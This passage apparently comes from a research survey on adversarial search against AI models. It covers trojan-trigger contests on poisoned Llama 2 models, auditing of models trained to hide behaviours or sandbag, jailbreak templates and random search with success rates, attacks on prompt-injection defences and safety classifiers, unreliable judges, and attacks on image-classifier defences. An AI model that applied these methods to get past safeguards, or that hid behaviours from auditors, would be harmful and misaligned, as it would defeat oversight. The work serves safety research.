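Planted faults also let researchers test searches on text. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. The organisers trained five versions of Meta's Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned the training so that a different secret string would switch off each version's refusals. Contestants had full access to the models and had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each. A separate model scored the replies for safety, and the contestant with the lowest total over the five models won.

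Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, so even a string of only five tokens has

$$32{,}001^5 \approx 3.4\times 10^{22}$$

possible values. The winning team, Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose work on jailbreaks uses similar methods, reduced this number by comparing the five models with each other. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which changes during training. All five models came from the same base model and therefore started with the same embeddings. The tokens of a secret string had appeared unusually often in one model's training data, so the team expected their embeddings to have moved further than those of other tokens.

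For each pair of models, they ranked all tokens by the distance between their two embeddings and kept the top 1,000. A token remained a candidate for a given model only if it was in the top 1,000 in the comparisons with all four others. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the remaining one. With 62 candidates, the number of five-token strings is

$$62^5 \approx 9.2\times 10^{8}$$

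or about 37 trillion times fewer. At 10 milliseconds per try, checking all of them would take 106 days, compared with about ten trillion years for the full vocabulary. With 480 candidates there are still 2.5 × 10¹³ strings. Random search does not have to check every string, but it can make little progress if nearly all the changes it tries involve irrelevant tokens.

The runner-up also compared embeddings, then completed some of the strings by guessing English words. The organisers had helped by announcing that some triggers were readable. The third-placed team did not compare models. It used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising strings, together with greedy coordinate gradient. A lower score means less safe replies:

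| String | Model 1 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Third place (no comparison of models) | −6.1 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| Second place (comparison) | −5.8 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| First place (comparison) | −7.0 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| The planted strings | −12.0 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |

Knowledge of the embeddings made the biggest difference on model 5, where the third-placed team barely got below the score for an ordinary request. The same team beat the runner-up on model 1, where the comparison left the most candidates. We would expect this pattern if the reduced vocabulary was what helped.

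The teams differed in their algorithms, computing power and effort, so it is not a controlled experiment. The third-placed team also had some inside knowledge, since it used harmful replies from an older poisoned model as examples to aim for. Andriushchenko and colleagues call random search over the whole vocabulary particularly inefficient, but give no score for it to compare with their own.

Model 4 is an exception that favours the other approach. The winners noticed that this model often refused in nearly the same words. They used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely, whether or not the tokens' embeddings had moved. The resulting string scored lower than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. A search restricted to suspected trojan tokens could not have found this string.

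Comparing embeddings requires several models with the same starting point and different trojans, which Rando and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also poisoned 25% of the training data, although earlier work found that 5% is enough. It is not known whether the embeddings would still reveal the trigger at lower rates.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits in a much larger programme, which was funded for several years by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which was fast and worked best on small models when clean and trojaned examples were available for reference. Others searched for an input that would set off the trojan. This took far more computing time but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's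 contests, especially as models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work.

### Auditors looking for hidden behaviours

More recent studies plant habits instead of secret strings. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

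An agent with only a chat interface found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When the researchers also gave it reports from Petri, an auditing program that puts a model through prepared scenarios, the success rate fell to 30.9%. Petri's 106 default scenarios are generic in that they are the same for every target, but they reflect a strong guess about what misbehaviour looks like, with a focus on high-stakes sabotage. Few of the 14 behaviours fit that description.

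The effect of the reports varied widely around the average. They raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that agreed with users' mistakes, a fault that tends to emerge over several turns of conversation. For models that withheld information to protect animals, the number of successes dropped from 60 to 37. Agents that read the reports questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them pursued ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. In the theoretical models, a wrong prior wastes only the tests spent on it, but here it also distracted the agent from questions it would otherwise have asked.

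The best results came from tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the target. One of these tools had the target continue plain text outside the chat format, and it raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. When the agent had to write such texts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. The gain from using a second model seems to have come from trying a larger and more varied set of inputs, not from knowing more about the target.

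Some tools did help the agent obtain specific knowledge. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The chat-only agent rarely discovered this. When a tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

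Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared informed and uninformed auditors more directly in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through each model and its original version, and averaged the difference in internal activations over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words, it often pointed to the subject of the training. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

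An AI agent that received this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with both versions, and over 30 times as good at identifying details. The informed agent also had white-box access, which may explain part of the gap. Comparing a model with a related model without the fault also helped in both SaTML contests. A developer usually has the version from before the latest round of training, but an outside tester often does not.

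### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan usually creates an unusually strong link between trigger and response. The traces that Minder and colleagues used appear to be a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a theme common to all its new training data. Mixing unrelated text into that data removed most of the traces. A tool that relies on such traces could do well on planted faults but poorly on faults that emerged gradually from varied training.

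Planted faults can also be harder to find, especially if the people planting them want the search to fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) divided researchers into two teams. One trained five models, some of which hid their abilities in tests (sandbagging), and the other tried to identify which ones did. In a practice round where the first team made little effort to deceive, simple questioning mostly worked. In the real game, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly after 160 hours. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. Taylor, Black and colleagues think faults planted by an adversary may be harder to detect than accidental ones.

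The list of planted faults is also incomplete, because the model has other faults that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans" when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their starting model already had, so an agent could report a real problem and get no credit.

Agents' success depends heavily on how researchers plant the faults, even when the faults are the same. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker method, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger one.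 The tool that continued plain text succeeded more than 80% of the time on document-trained models, probably because its format resembled their training. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tester who faces a new model does not know which of these groups its natural faults resemble, if any.

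## Experiments that add or remove one piece of knowledge

The auditors and contest teams that looked for planted faults differed in several ways, so it is hard to say how much any one piece of knowledge helped them. An ablation tests this more directly. The researcher runs a search, changes one part of it and runs it again on the same target. Papers on new attacks often include a few ablations, mostly to show that each part of the proposed method helps, but they tend to leave out the combinations that would show whether a much simpler method does as well.

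### The starting point

Andriushchenko and colleagues built their jailbreaks from up to three parts. The first is a hand-written template with a gap for the harmful request. It sets rules for the reply and steers the model away from refusing. The second is random search over a string of tokens at the end of the template. The third is reuse, which starts the search from a string that already worked for an easier request to the same model. The team wrote their standard template by adjusting its rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so it contains a lot of knowledge about how chatbots respond but little about the other targets.

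They tried 50 harmful requests on each model and counted a success only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the reply the highest possible score. A dash marks a combination for which they give no result:

| Target | Standard template alone | With random search | With random search and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
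| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| R2D2 | 8% | – | 12% |

On Llama-2, the template alone succeeded on none of the requests. Adding the search raised success to half of them, and adding reuse raised it to all of them. On Llama-3, the search already succeeded on every request, so reuse could only make the attack faster. The reused string is also a kind of task-specific knowledge, since it works on this particular model, but the search finds it without anyone having to study the model.

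R2D2 is a research model trained to resist strings made by greedy coordinate gradient. It learned to refuse requests followed by an odd string, which is also the form of the standard template with a search string attached. The team wrote a template with a different structure, which includes an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. This new template succeeded on 90% of requests without search and 100% with random search. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, also resisted the standard template, and adding random search made little difference. After the team adapted the template by hand, guided by the model's output probabilities on a single request, it worked on 72% of requests without search.

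The template that raised the success rate by 82 percentage points on R2D2 did not help on Llama-2, where its success rate was 0%. With search and reuse, it reached 76%, compared with 100% for the standard template. The 76% is doubtful, because a simpler judge that looks for refusal phrases accepted only 16%.

Small changes in presentation had similarly uneven effects. The team tried a string they had found on GPT-4, along with the template, on Anthropic's Claude models. With one attempt per request, moving the template's rules from the user's message to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) raised the success rate on Claude 2.0 from 2% to 90%. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the same change lowered it from 86% to 70%. Claude 3 Opus resisted the template with the rules in either position. But Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of the model's reply, and when the team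 also did this, 76% of first attempts succeeded.

Neither a template nor a search is enough in every case, because they fail for different reasons. A template is a single guess, and if the model refuses, the refusal reveals little about what to change. Random search is guided by a score, but it changes only the string at the end of the prompt, so it cannot remove a feature of the template that the model has learned to refuse. In the earlier formula for restarts, *B* is the set of starting points from which the search can reach a failure, and the template helps determine whether the search starts in *B*.

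The most important missing ablation is random search without a template. The template scored 0% on Llama-2 by itself and 50% when combined with the search, so it may have been essential to that result or contributed nothing. An earlier test of greedy coordinate gradient, which uses no template, had reached 54% on the same model. The team also did not try every template on every model or report how many hours they spent writing templates. Those hours are needed to compare the work of writing templates with the compute required for more searching.

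Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) supply part of the missing comparison in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, where they ran a random search with neither a template nor gradients. With about 250,000 model evaluations and a 20-token string, the basic version broke Llama-2 on 42% of requests. Greedy coordinate gradient reached 45% with the same budget, a difference well within the margin of error.

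They then changed how the search chooses its final string. The basic version submits the string with the best value of the objective. The full version keeps candidates from the whole run, tries 100 of them on the target model and has a judge select those that actually produce harmful replies. Together with a stricter loss function, this raised the success rate to 78% with a single final prompt and 80% with several. Much of the gain may come from the extra attempts, since the full version tests 100 candidates on the target before it submits its final prompt.

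At its best settings, the full version reached 90.2% on Llama-2 and 92.7% on Llama-3. A template with random search reached 82.0% and 95.0%, but Nurlanov and colleagues took these figures from other papers, so they are only roughly comparable. The results still suggest that a hand-written template is unnecessary on these two models if the search is good enough. Some of the strings contained crude versions of tricks that people put in templates, such as asking the model to play a role. Despite the paper's title, the search used a prior, because it aimed for a response that opens by agreeing to the request. Nurlanov and colleagues did not test it on R2D2, the model for which the right template made the biggest difference.

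### The algorithm

The rule for proposing the next input can also contain knowledge. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to write better algorithms for attacking language models, not to write jailbreaks directly. An agent reads the code and results of earlier algorithms, writes a new one, tests it within a fixed computing budget and uses the result to plan its next attempt.

The main experiment used a deliberately meaningless task. The algorithm had to find a string of 15 tokens that makes a model output ten tokens drawn at random. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce those ten tokens and rises as they become less likely.

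The researchers varied how much the agents knew about earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with a library of 33 published methods, compared with 2.12 when it started with greedy coordinate gradient alone. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. The library concerns a family of search problems rather than a particular target, but it greatly lowered the loss for both agents.

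The comparison does not fully isolate the library's effect. Agents with the library also received the earlier methods' results and started from the strongest one, which probably widened the gap. Agents without it had internet access, which may have narrowed it. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and downloaded a small model to help with the search, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of greedy coordinate gradient. Even without the library, Opus 4.6 did better than the strongest published method with its usual settings (a loss of 3.78), but not after automatic tuning lowered that method's loss to 1.70.

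The agents mostly combined parts of existing algorithms and tuned the result. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck, such as changing some tokens at random if nothing has improved for a while. Recombination still worked better than tuning alone. When the researchers gave a conventional tuning program 100 trials on each of 25 published methods, none came close to 0.12.

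They then tried the agents' algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection, material that the model reads contains instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The attack had to make the model output a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The best algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published method succeeded in 82% after tuning. The agents had developed their algorithms on three unrelated models, without any prompt injection and without seeing the defence. Only the algorithms were transferred, and they searched for new strings with full access to Meta's model.

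A meaningless task may have helped because random tokens have few patterns to exploit, so an algorithm has to be good at searching in general. GPT-5.5 did find one shortcut. Because the input was longer than the required output, an algorithm could start with an input that contained the required output. The algorithm that used this shortcut had a loss of 0.09, the lowest during development, but it did worse than the tuned published methods on Meta's model.

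In another experiment in *Claudini*, the agent worked against a specific target from the start. It developed algorithms to attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe, using a single harmful request. On 40 other requests, the best algorithm got past the check 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published method. The researchers also supplied knowledge through the objective by writing the desired output in the model's own format, so that it would skip its reasoning and declare the message safe.

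The results do not show whether it is better to develop an algorithm on a generic task or on the real target. Testing that would require trying the algorithms from the random-token task on OpenAI's model and comparing them with the ones developed there, or doing the reverse on Meta's model. The 100% result shows that a generic task can be enough to beat published methods on one well-defended model, but not whether a tailored task would have done so sooner, or whether a generic task would be enough where success is harder to define than the output of a single word.

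Whether using a piece of knowledge counts as cheating can depend on the purpose of the test. When the agent ran out of ideas for attacking OpenAI's model, it began each run from the best string of the previous one. Much the same reuse took Andriushchenko and colleagues from 50% to 100% on Llama-2. The *Claudini* researchers treated the agent's reuse as cheating because they wanted a better algorithm, not a better string for one request. This and similar tricks lowered the loss during development but did not help on new requests.

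### The objective

Most of these searches aim for a reply that opens with agreement. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested how often a harmful answer follows. They ran greedy coordinate gradient on four models and labelled 800 replies by hand. As the loss fell, the models refused outright less often but gave more replies that were incomplete or missed the point, sometimes as a joke. More than 80% of attacks failed even at the lowest losses. Most replies still failed when the researchers wrote the agreeable opening into the reply themselves, which is equivalent to a perfect search, so a better algorithm would have helped little.

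One experiment replaced the standard response opening with openings chosen for each model. Language models without safety training wrote the candidates, and a program selected those that the target was already fairly likely to use and tended to follow with a complete harmful answer. With the same search algorithm, the new openings raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%. The rate reached 80% when the search could write the entire prompt instead of only adding a string. Even replacing just the first word of the opening with one that Llama-3 uses more often improved the results.

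Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, also kept the search algorithm but stopped aiming for a fixed opening. In each round, their program

1. collects up to four replies, including some that the model has just given to the current prompt;
2. asks a judge model how harmful each one is;
3. changes the string so that replies with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

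In place of the likelihood of one chosen opening, the search now tries to raise the average harmfulness of the model's replies:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(Y \mid \tilde{x})}\left[\text{Reward}(y, \tilde{x})\right]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt including the string, *y* a reply and the reward the judge's score. The success rate roughly doubled on Llama 2 and Llama 3. On a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to produce gibberish when it encounters unsafe content, it rose from 2% to 50%.

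Both changes adapt the objective to the target, but only the first requires someone to prepare the knowledge in advance. Geisler and colleagues' program learns from the target's replies as it runs and would work unchanged on a different model, so it counts as a generic search. A tester who had tried only the older generic search on the defended model would have seen a 2% success rate and might have concluded that the defence worked. The new search takes more computation per round because the model must generate full replies, and the quality of its judge limits its results.

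### The definition of failure

Many kinds of failure have no ready-made judge. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to build one from the target's own outputs. They wanted to make text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, say obviously false things. They first collected a varied sample of 20,000 statements from the model. Paid workers labelled each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. The researchers added the third label after finding that many of the model's statements were opinions, vague or too obscure to judge.

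They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to reward a second language model for writing prompts that led GPT-3 to make false statements. For comparison, they repeated the process with two other sets of labels. One came from CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims that people had marked as true or false. The other consisted of ChatGPT's labels for the same 20,000 statements:

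| Source of the classifier's labels | Statements it called false before the search | After the search | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Text about US politics, some of it resembling misinformation |
| ChatGPT, on the same statements | 17% | 76% | Abuse and strings that look like code |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Abuse and descriptions of violence |

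The search based on CREAK was the most successful by the classifiers' own scores, but when the researchers read its outputs, they saw that most were not claims. The search had found other text that this classifier labeled false, which is easy if the classifier was trained only on proper claims and must label everything either true or false.

The comparison with CREAK removes the target's own statements and the "neither" label at the same time. The run with ChatGPT's labels had both and still failed, so they are not sufficient. That run also replaced the human labellers with ChatGPT, which agreed with them on only 54% of the statements. Casper and colleagues conclude that the human labels were essential.

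It is less clear why they helped. In a validation test, the classifier trained on them recognised only 44% of false statements and 19% of the "neither" statements, whereas the CREAK classifier was right about 75% or more of the time on its own data. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary text therefore did not indicate how well it would stand up to a search. The evidence that the successful search worked is also weaker than the evidence that the other two failed. Many of the political outputs are garbled fragments, and the researchers judged them by the classifier's scores and by reading examples, without new human labels. The experiment is stronger evidence that a generic definition of failure can ruin a search than that a tailored one fixes it.

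The same team also searched for toxic text from GPT-2-xl, an older model. Fewer than 1% of its sentences were toxic when it wrote freely, compared with 31% of its replies to the prompts that the search produced. An off-the-shelf toxicity classifier replaced the human labellers, so this run does not test the value of a tailored definition. It does test a preference for variety among the prompts, which is a very generic prior. When the researchers removed the variety term from the reward, the search got stuck on prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", none of which produced toxic text.

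### What happens to a judge under attack

Developers usually test judge models on ordinary replies, but a search keeps trying inputs until the judge reports a failure, and that report may be a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four models and used one judge to select replies that looked harmful. People checked 6,642 of these replies and considered only 1,437 harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

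The researchers left out every reply that the first judge had labeled safe, including all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result does not mean that such judges are right half the time in normal use. But the remaining replies determine an attack's reported success rate.

One of the attacks was best-of-N, a simple generic search that tries up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies of a request and counts as successful if a judge flags any reply as harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand and the model never gives a harmful one. Then 100 attempts would produce a false success about 10% of the time, and 10,000 attempts would almost always produce one. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but it fell to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that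 people had confirmed as harmful.

That correction somewhat underrates best-of-N because it assumes that each success depends on a single flagged reply. An attack that runs for long enough can collect several, as the researchers recommend. Taking a vote among judges helps less because they tend to make the same mistakes. When all the others were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge was usually wrong too.

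Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave no definition, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the matter to the judge. They then applied eight common judges to the same replies. According to the labels of one of the researchers, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was easier to break:

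| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's successful replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool flagged many of Llama-3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Raising the threshold for success from 3 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 lowered the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

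Wan and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack, which uses white-box access to remove the model's tendency to refuse. Every judge scored it 58 to 91 percentage points above greedy coordinate gradient. A different judge is therefore unlikely to erase a gap as large as the one between the two templates on R2D2, but it could easily erase a gap of a few points, such as the one on Llama-3 between searching with and without a template.

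### Failures that take an expert to recognise

When Wan and colleagues labelled replies, they found that someone who can program can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The problem is worse in medicine, because a dangerous answer may be polite, fluent and free of any word that a general safety filter flags.

Some researchers therefore start from failures that matter in clinical practice. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to train a safer medical model, researchers wrote about 10,000 adversarial questions in Chinese, meant to make a model prescribe drugs without authority, for example, or recommend treatments that violate clinical guidelines. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removes facts needed for a safe answer and examines models that still answer confidently. A judge that checks only for harmful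 wording would miss this failure, because recognizing it requires knowing what is missing from the question.

General judge models sometimes assess these failures poorly, and they can be too lenient or too strict. In the study of missing information, they were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reported the opposite problem with its main judge. Clinicians reviewed answers that this judge had called unsafe and a second judge had called safe, and they agreed with the second judge on all 46 that they could assess. The main judge caught 7 of 8 real failures in another sample, but it raised too many false alarms. A search guided by the lenient judges would miss failures, while one guided by the strict judge would report false ones.

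A general model can sometimes apply medical categories well. For *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians read 1,200 replies to people who said they planned to treat themselves, and labelled each reply safe, unsafe or "leaky", an intermediate category. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' final labels 94.3% of the time. It did worst on leaky replies, where its F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) was 0.58, compared with about 0.95 or more for the other two categories. The physicians had trouble with leaky replies too, since nearly three quarters of their initial disagreements involved a reply that at least one of them had called leaky.

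Only 48 of the 1,200 replies were in that category, so it had little effect on the overall agreement. A search could produce far more such replies. If it changes a prompt step by step and stops as soon as the judge reports a failure, many of its results will be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the judge and the physicians are least reliable.

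## Attacks on published defences: standard methods against tailored ones

Image classifiers are convenient for comparing attacks because a label is either right or wrong, which leaves little room for dispute about what counts as a failure. The developers of a defence usually publish its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Other researchers can then attack the same classifier in a different way and see whether the share falls.

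An image is robust only if no permitted change to it fools the classifier. Nobody can try every change, so the published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. If a later attack produces a lower figure, that figure is closer to the truth. It is harder to tell why the earlier attack failed on images where the later one succeeded. The later team may have known more about the defence, or it may simply have run a better standard attack for longer.

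### How defences hid their gradients

In most of computer security, skilled people find the best attacks, and programs outdo them only at simple search problems such as guessing passwords. Nasr and colleagues recount that image classifiers were an exception, where projected gradient descent takes little compute and broke defences far more reliably than any person could. No person can calculate how to change every pixel at once, as gradient descent does, so human attackers wrote the code and decided what it should optimise.

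By 2018, gradient attacks had become the usual test for new defences, and many defences passed it by making the gradient useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which this happens, often without the developers intending it, and a way round each:

| What the defence does | Effect on the gradient | Way round it |
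|---|---|---|
| Includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding pixel values | It is missing or wrong | Run the real defence, but compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step |
| Alters the image or the network at random | It changes from run to run | Average it over many runs |
| Processes the image in a long loop | It shrinks to nothing or explodes | Search over other variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged |

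The approximation can be very crude. Suppose a defence cleans up each image with a function *g* before passing it to the classifier *f*. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can pretend that *g* does nothing when computing the gradient at an image $\hat{x}$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still reaches a failure.

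Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to 9% or less and that of the seventh to 55%. One of the other two was adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' method of training a classifier on attacked images. It kept 47% accuracy, and the attacks did not contradict its published claims.

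A tester can often spot a hidden gradient without knowing how the defence works. For instance, random guessing should not find failures that a gradient attack misses, and an attack that sees only the classifier's outputs should not beat one that can also use gradients. If the attacker may change an image without limit, success should reach 100%, since any image can then become any other. When a defence fails one of these checks, the tester knows that the gradient search is broken, so finding no failures with it is not evidence that the defence is safe.

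### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Developers learned from this, and by 2020 they were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks of their own, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and circumvented every one. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without fitting it to their own defence. Tramèr's team instead read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might be weak, tried the simplest attack that would test the guess, and revised it. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

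One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, hides its gradients on purpose. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, **y**. The defence keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, *k* was a tenth of the length of the list. Even a tiny change to the image alters which numbers are in the top tenth, and this makes the network's output jump. Between jumps the loss hardly changes, so the gradient contains no information about the loss beyond the next jump.

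The developers reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Tramèr and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps instead of the developers' 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance.
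2. They plotted the loss close to an ordinary image and saw the plateaus and jumps, all within a change of 0.1%.
3. They reasoned that the average slope over a wider area might still lead to a failure, and that they could estimate it by sampling.
4. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 copies of the image with random noise added.

Apart from a constant, the direction of each step was

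$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_j), y), \qquad M = 20{,}000$$

where $\delta_j$ is the noise in copy *j*. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. Since adversarial training works much better than this by itself, the defence had made the second network weaker.

Here the team used the usual loss *L*, and knowledge of the defence only changed how they estimated its gradient. The estimate took two million gradient calculations per image, 5,000 times as many as the 400-step attack. The team did not test the 400-step attack with 5,000 restarts, so their result does not separate the effect of better knowledge from the effect of much more computation.

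For seven of the other twelve defences, the task-specific knowledge went into the attack's objective. One of these defences, from the paper *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. This test catches standard attacks because projected gradient descent makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, while attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce borderline images whose label flips when noise is added. The developers had tried projected gradient descent with averaging over the noise, and it rarely got past the defence. They claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks.

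Tramèr and colleagues kept projected gradient descent but gave it a different goal. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another category and changed the attacked image *x′* until its list of scores, *z*, matched:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The classifier then gave the wrong label every time, with an ordinary level of confidence, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When the team also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The developers had used the same optimiser and averaging, so the new objective probably explains most of the difference.

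### A fixed set of attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much a tester can achieve without any tailoring. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every classifier and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

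- projected gradient descent with an automatic step size, which starts large and halves when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a new loss function;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, the random search that changes whole squares of an image.

The new loss fixes a common problem. With the usual loss, the gradient is so small when a classifier is almost certain of its answer that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore divided one gap between scores by another, so that any such constant cancels out:

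$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The formula reflects knowledge of how defences tend to defeat attacks, but it applies unchanged to any classifier with at least three categories.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models without random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, its result was within 0.03 points of a figure the developers had used 180 restarts to reach. AutoAttack used about as much computing power as the original evaluations had on average, so a bigger budget does not explain the gap. Many developers had overestimated their defences because they used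 standard attacks badly, and Croce and Hein showed this without needing to study the individual defences.

Running several different attacks was essential. On one model, replacing the usual loss with the new one in the gradient attack lowered accuracy under attack from 89.48% to 0%.

AutoAttack also ran on a network with k-Winners-Take-All. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack, later gave the random search 30 restarts on this model:

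| Attack on k-Winners-Take-All | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' own tests | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.3% (the same as with no attack) |
| Gradient attack, usual loss | 40.0% |
| Gradient attack, new loss | 32.3% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.4% |
| All four together (AutoAttack) | 18.5% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.4% |

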